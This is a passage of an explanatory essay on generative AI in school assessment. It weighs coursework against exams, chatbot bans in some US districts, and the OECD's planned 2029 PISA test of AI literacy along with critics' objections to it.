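In 2025, BGNES's *Artificial intelligence will soon be allowed in high school exams in Denmark* described a Danish trial that lets some students use any tool, including generative AI, for an hour while they prepare for an oral English exam. They can use a chatbot to find ideas and practise phrases, but then have to present the topic to an examiner in English without it.

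The boundary is much weaker when students do both kinds of task at home. New Zealand's guidance allows AI for brainstorming and early research when teachers aren't assessing those steps, and students in England can use AI in A-level coursework if they reference it. A teacher who receives the finished essay can't easily tell whether the student used the chatbot only for research. Students who follow the rules may therefore get lower marks than those who ignore them.

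Marks for tasks done with AI are also a poor measure of how much a student knows. If most of a class submits work of a chatbot's standard, as the students who rushed their homework did in the Chinese study, their marks will be too similar to distinguish strong students from weak ones. Schools can still set such tasks to teach students to use AI well, but the tasks should count for little in a grade meant to show independent knowledge. Schools should also give everyone the same tool, or students whose parents pay for a better one will have an advantage.

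### The case for keeping coursework

Moving all assessment into the exam hall would solve the authorship problem for most students, so defenders of coursework have to show what would be lost. Mackinnon calls keeping extended writing outside exams "vital" because it tests a combination of skills that exams do not. All seven systems in Mackinnon's review assess such writing in some form, although in England and Singapore it plays little or no part before age 16. Mackinnon wrote the review for an exam body that uses coursework, but the point about skills is sound, because professional writers and scientists rarely produce their best work in a single sitting without notes.

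Coursework is also a way of learning. Ofqual argues in its letter that students who let a chatbot do the work miss the learning that coursework should provide. Experiments in school subjects support the idea that writing helps students learn. This is a reason to set long essays, but schools can do so without counting them towards a qualification. Many students would then put in less effort, however.

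The Scottish teachers' union, EIS, argues in *Advice on N5 and Higher English Folio* that exam-only assessment disadvantages students from poorer homes, and that a portfolio of coursework gives them another way to show what they have learned. This is plausible for students who have nowhere quiet to revise or who panic in exams. But coursework is also unfair, because better-off students are more likely to have a tutor or parent who can improve an essay. Free chatbots may have narrowed that advantage, but only by making unearned help more widely available.

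A short supervised component could keep most of the benefits. Students might research and draft a history essay for a month, then write the final version at school using unannotated copies of their sources, as students in Northern Ireland do in English. They could still memorise paragraphs written by a chatbot, but they would have to learn something in the process.

### Restricting access to chatbots

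Some authorities want to limit the use of chatbots instead. New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students for the 2026–27 school year, according to The Star. *Global Study Links Heavy AI Use to Lower Student Scores* (McNamara, 2026) reported that the Bend-La Pine district in Oregon blocks all AI tools on students' devices except those it has approved. The district says that it chooses tools that support teaching and protect students' privacy.

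PISA is weak evidence for the New York ban, because it tested 15-year-olds and most American middle-school students are 14 or younger. A better argument for the ban is that younger children are still learning basic skills, which is why the OECD recommends teaching those skills first without generative AI. The ban is also too recent for exam results to show whether it works.

Bend-La Pine's approach leaves room for AI tutoring tools, which can help when teachers plan their use. But neither policy can stop students from using a phone at home, where they do most of their homework. Riley complains that adults seem unwilling to stop teenagers from automating their thinking, and a serious attempt to do so would need parents as well as schools. Restrictions can protect lesson time, but they don't help a teacher work out who wrote the homework, so a school that bans chatbots still has to decide how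 much a homework mark should count.

### The 2029 PISA test of media and AI literacy

The OECD plans to add a test of media and AI literacy to PISA in 2029. Unlike the 2025 questionnaire, it could measure how well students judge AI-generated information. Researchers could then check whether students who are good at judging a chatbot's answers also score higher in science when they use one often. That would be a more direct test of the OECD's view that teaching matters, though it still wouldn't prove cause.

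In *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* (2025), education researchers Couture, Martini and Robertson object that the OECD is moving too fast. They consider terms such as "AI skills" too vague to test, and warn that a single international standard would push very different school systems towards the same idea of AI literacy. Governments care about their PISA rankings, so they might also neglect other subjects to make room for AI lessons.

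They also question who benefits from the AI literacy framework. The OECD and the European Commission developed it with Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, and took advice from TeachAI, a wider group whose advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies would gain if schools treated AI as an essential subject. Their involvement is a good reason for the OECD to publish sample questions early and let teachers with no commercial interest review them, though it does not make the framework wrong.

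Couture and colleagues add that the draft framework mentions AI 442 times and teachers only 10 times. This is weaker evidence, since a document about AI literacy will mention AI often, and a description of what students should know may not cover who teaches them. The objection about vague terms is more serious. If the test mostly rewards careful reading and general knowledge, strong readers will do well whether or not anyone has taught them about AI, and schools will learn little beyond what they already know from the PISA reading test.
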